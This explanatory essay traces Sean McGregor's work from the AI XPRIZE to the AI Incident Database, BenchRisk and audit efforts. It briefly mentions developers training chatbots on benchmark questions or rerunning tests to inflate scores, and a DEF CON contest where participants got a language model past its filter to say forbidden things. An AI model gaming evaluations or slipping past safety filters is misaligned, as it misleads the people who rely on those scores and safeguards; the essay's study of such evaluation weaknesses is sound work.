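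The most informative results came roughly two to four years after the final. Zzapp's São Tomé study appeared in April 2023, its Obuasi study in March 2024 and Aifred's trial in August 2025. A company that examined itself only before launch would miss this kind of evidence, so a law based on the prize would need to make companies report again once people were using their products.

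## From the prize to incident records and benchmark tests

In late 2018, while the AI XPRIZE was still running, McGregor began collecting reports of harm from AI systems already in use. The collection became the AI Incident Database (AIID). He later helped devise BenchRisk, a method for judging how far people can rely on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. Documents from the time connect the prize to the database, but the prize's link to BenchRisk is mostly that McGregor worked on both.

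### The Partnership on AI

The database was developed at the Partnership on AI, an organization funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. McGregor represented the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit partner. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database to researchers. It lists the foundation as his first affiliation, with a footnote about his role at the Partnership. The Partnership's launch announcement of November 2020, *When AI Systems Fail*, also describes him as a technical lead for the prize. A preview version of the AI Incident Database's About page lists Neama Dadkhahnikoo, the former XPRIZE director who had explained the contest's judging, as a non-voting board member.

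XPRIZE gave McGregor his seat in the organization where the database began. It is less certain whether he also got the idea for the database from the prize, because he has told the story in several ways.

According to the account closest to the events, The Next Web's *A closer look at the AI Incident Database of machine learning failures* (2021), members of the Partnership on AI were discussing a taxonomy of AI failures in 2018 but had no collection of failures to classify. McGregor knew that aviation kept databases of accidents and incidents, and he committed at a Partnership meeting to building one for AI. The Partnership's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail* also traces the project to the needs of the organization's own research community.

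A news report confirms the date. In November 2018, Shen (2018), in *Here's Why Members of This AI Partnership With Google and Facebook Want…*, quoted the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, saying that the group was building a database of AI failures. Lyons hoped to release it in early 2019, but it appeared more than a year and a half later. Shen also wrote that the airline industry was putting the database together. No later account repeats this, and it may be a confused reference to the aviation databases that McGregor used as a model.

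A later interview, HostingAdvice's *How This Project Uses Harm Reporting to Engineer a Safer World*, describes McGregor as the contest's skeptic, who examined what harm might come from projects meant to do good. It quotes him as saying that this "helped inspire the start" of the database, because "we needed to figure out what to worry about". He also says it was useful to have a collection of events that "we don't want to incentivize" again.

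This is good evidence that the prize mattered to him, but it is a recollection. He mentions the release of ChatGPT, so he was speaking at least four years after he began the database. The contest's guidelines had also required an ethical evaluation since 2016, and no source says that the judges consulted the database.

His other interviews add little. On Into AI Safety, he mentions the prize and the database one after the other, but the transcript is missing words there and shows only that the two overlapped. On the podcast Practical AI in February 2026, he moved from discussing his wildfire research to the chip company Syntiant without mentioning the prize. He said the database was a project that got away from him because it filled a need.

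These accounts are compatible if each describes a different part of the AIID's origin. The Partnership's discussion prompted the database, and aviation was its model. McGregor took the idea of giving each case a public number from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system does this for software flaws. His wildfire research had already made him wary of what happens when a system is no longer under its designer's control, and the prize gave him a practical need for examples. The Encyclopedia of Life, a central collection to which many people contribute, may be an older influence. It inspired his undergraduate thesis, which was about using volunteers' observations to model where wildlife lives. The AIID looks rather similar to the encyclopedia, but McGregor does not make that connection himself.

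### How the AIID works

Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one they have already recorded. All reports about the same event share an incident number. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports about the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft.

Keeping the reports separate lets readers see where they conflict. In the Boeing case, people disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame human factors. An editor writing a single official summary would have had to take a side. Several reports also make an incident easier to find, because different writers use different words for the same event.

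McGregor treated classification the same way. Each group could create its own taxonomy, or set of labels, under its own name. In his mock-up, a fairness organization labels incidents involving racial bias while a business consultancy labels them by industry. A user can filter by both, and neither group has to accept the other's categories. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced the first set in July 2021, almost three years after the discussion that had stalled for lack of data.

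The 2020 paper attributes this design to the politics of the Partnership. In 2018, a working group there considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. Such an organization was unlikely to agree on an official account of every AI failure. For the same reason, incidents at first had numbers but no titles.

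The database's handling of disagreement may remind readers of the prize's final, where XPRIZE published an advocate's and a critic's case for each team. McGregor does not make this comparison, and it is limited because the jury had to choose a winner, while the editors of a database can leave a disagreement open indefinitely.

The word "incident" was also a compromise. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor (2026) explains that "accident" would exclude deliberate harm and "vulnerability" doesn't describe an event. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, or close call, but if the fire burns someone, it is an accident. The AIID uses "incident" for both.

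At launch the database held 1,174 reports about 77 incidents, McGregor told the newsletter The Batch for *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. The Next Web mistakenly gave the number of reports, more than 1,000, as the number of incidents. In February 2026 McGregor gave the totals as more than 5,000 reports and more than 1,000 incidents, and by May there were 6,173 reports. The average has therefore fallen from about 15 reports per incident to roughly five. A few famous cases can distort an average, but newer incidents seem to be covered from fewer viewpoints, which weakens one of the design's main advantages.

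Most of the reports are journalism. McGregor values this because journalists check the basic facts, but he says that the database can only prove that a kind of harm occurs and struggles to show how often. Newspapers lose interest in a failure once it becomes common. The database also lacks a count of how much people use each system, which a rate requires:

rate of harm = harmful events ÷ amount of use

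If harmful events involving driverless cars doubled while the miles driven tripled, harm per mile would fall by a third, yet the database could show twice as many incidents. McGregor uses driverless cars to make the same distinction in his slides, and concludes that estimating current trends from incident data is possible but very hard.

### Why others share so little

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections alongside the AIID and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, written in June 2026, he concedes that this has not happened in the way he hoped.

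Companies know the most about why their systems fail, but a frank internal record of harm can become evidence against them in court. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

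Governments face a political version of the same problem. They have long gathered data on security flaws, and most people accept that this helps companies and the public. But data on harm can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical cases. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a route to federal reporting.

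McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. He thinks governments should start with security incidents and label them as such.

This advice is realistic, but it gives up a lot. A requirement that has passed through a legal department may improve one company's product without competitors learning what went wrong, and the database began as a way to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. Starting with security also leaves out failures that don't involve an attack. In one of McGregor's favourite incidents, a traffic camera read the word "knitter" on a pedestrian's shirt, partly covered by a purse strap, as a licence plate, and a man received a citation in the mail. His slides suggest that work on such cases could start with governments, which use a lot of AI themselves and so have their own reasons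 to record its accidents.

### BenchRisk

An incident record is written after the harm has happened, whereas a benchmark can test a system before anyone relies on it. But a buyer may misread a good score. McGregor complains that researchers designed most benchmarks to study AI, and companies then cite the scores when they release products. A new model may score better than an old one on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, and still be biased when used in software that screens job applicants.

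McGregor explained on Into AI Safety that BenchRisk starts with the conclusion a benchmark is meant to support. If the conclusion is that a chatbot won't help an arsonist, reviewers ask what could make it wrong. For instance, the benchmark's questions may not resemble those a real arsonist would ask, or developers may have trained the chatbot on the test.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 problems, or failure modes, and 196 safeguards against them. They sorted the problems by five qualities that a reliable benchmark needs. It should cover the use it claims to cover (comprehensiveness), make sense to its users (intelligibility), give stable results (consistency), avoid bias in those results (correctness) and stay valid as developers adapt to it (longevity).

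Each problem gets a score for risk:

risk = severity × likelihood

Experts estimate the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood always starts at 1, the worst case. Safeguards lower one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk.

One of the 57 problems is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them adjust a system until its score improves. The severity is 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts testing on demand. The experts estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 70%:

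remaining risk = 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, has no such restriction and earns nothing. If AILuminate added another safeguard that halved the remaining likelihood, the risk would fall to 0.12 and its total would rise to 0.68 points. The extra safeguard would add only 0.12 points because less risk was left.

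The team then converted the totals for each quality to a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. WinoGrande scored 86 for consistency and 4 for longevity. Only two of the 26 benchmarks scored above 30 for longevity, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. For example, the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52 for longevity, while the public version scored 9. McGregor and colleagues accept that secrecy can make a benchmark less useful to science, and they don't want every benchmark to be kept secret.

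All these scores rest on expert judgment. Five of the co-authors assessed BBQ separately, and all agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards. The team also compared longevity scores with how quickly AI systems had overtaken people on seven benchmarks, but that was far too few to draw a conclusion.

AILuminate's first place also calls for some caution. BenchRisk grew out of a list of problems that MLCommons had met in an earlier safety benchmark, and MLCommons built AILuminate to solve them, so it would be surprising if AILuminate did badly against that list. BenchRisk and AILuminate also share at least one author. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that working through benchmarks one at a time probably biased the method, in some ways for the benchmarks assessed early and in other ways against them. Still, the earlier MLCommons benchmark averaged only 41, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee a good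 score.

The team wants benchmark developers to score their own benchmarks in future, since they know details that outsiders don't. It will not ask them for evidence. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, thought this unrealistic because researchers have proposed many similar schemes and almost nobody uses them. McGregor replied that very few benchmarks are intended to guide real decisions, and that BenchRisk gives the developers of those few a way to state that intention and a higher standard to meet. Meanwhile, his team would keep scoring other people's benchmarks, giving some priority to those that companies cite when they release models. He expects the wider effort to take more than a hundred years.

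That answers the worry that nobody will bother, but authors may also describe their own work too favorably. Earlier in the interview, McGregor said he presumes good faith, partly because people who publish a benchmark may be liable if others rely on it. But he also cites liability to explain why companies keep quiet about incidents. Liability can discourage false claims, but only if outsiders can discover that they are false.

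McGregor co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit working out how outsiders should audit the most advanced AI systems. He compares this to financial auditing, in which an auditor checks a company's claim to have $10 million in the bank by asking the bank. Even a sound audit may not cover a buyer's exact circumstances, and McGregor says that for now a buyer has to run a pilot to find out how a system will behave in them.

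In Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the Fellows* (2025), McGregor says that developers will always use risk evaluations to improve their systems rather than measure them, unless customers, insurers or other outsiders demand independent information. This fits his earlier view that governments should force companies to examine themselves, but it puts more weight on who does the examining. It is harder to reconcile with BenchRisk's plan to take authors at their word, though the two don't quite conflict, because the people who write a benchmark are often not the developers whose systems it tests.

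### Judging, recording and testing

The BenchRisk paper does not mention the prize, and McGregor doesn't seem to have compared his three projects anywhere. The comparison below is therefore an inference from how each project works.

| Method | What it observes | Who supplies the evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI XPRIZE judging | A team's results and prospects during the contest | Mostly the teams, with questions from mentors and judges | Effects that appear later, and projects that never entered |
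| AIID | Harm and near harm from AI in use | Mostly journalists | Unreported harm, rates of harm, and benefits |
| BenchRisk | A benchmark's safeguards against misleading its users | The benchmark's documents or its authors | How the AI system behaves, and whether the safeguards work as well as experts think |

The prize asked teams to foresee problems, but McGregor has little faith in foresight alone. In Experiencing Data's *Fighting Fire with ML, the AI Incident Database, and Why Design Matters*, he said that even designers who work closely with users will fail to imagine some of the ways a system can go wrong. A record of past incidents partly makes up for this. In his 2020 paper, McGregor links such records directly to testing. He describes a camera system in China that shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and argues that engineers building self-driving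 cars should include such images in their safety tests.

One event can justify a new test without showing how common the problem is. McGregor encountered this difference when he helped judge a contest to find flaws in a language model at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Participants would get the model to say something forbidden and come to collect their money, and the judges would send them back for evidence of a systematic weakness. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, as its makers claim. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a single success hardly counts against the claim. The AIID's editors do not need evidence of a pattern, because even one wrongful arrest belongs in the database, however rare such arrests are.

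The prize's judges also considered whether an AI system does any good, which McGregor's later projects don't assess. If Marinus's software led police to the wrong person and a newspaper reported it, the case could enter the AIID. But the database doesn't record victims the software helped police find, so readers can't use it to judge whether the rescues outweigh the mistakes.
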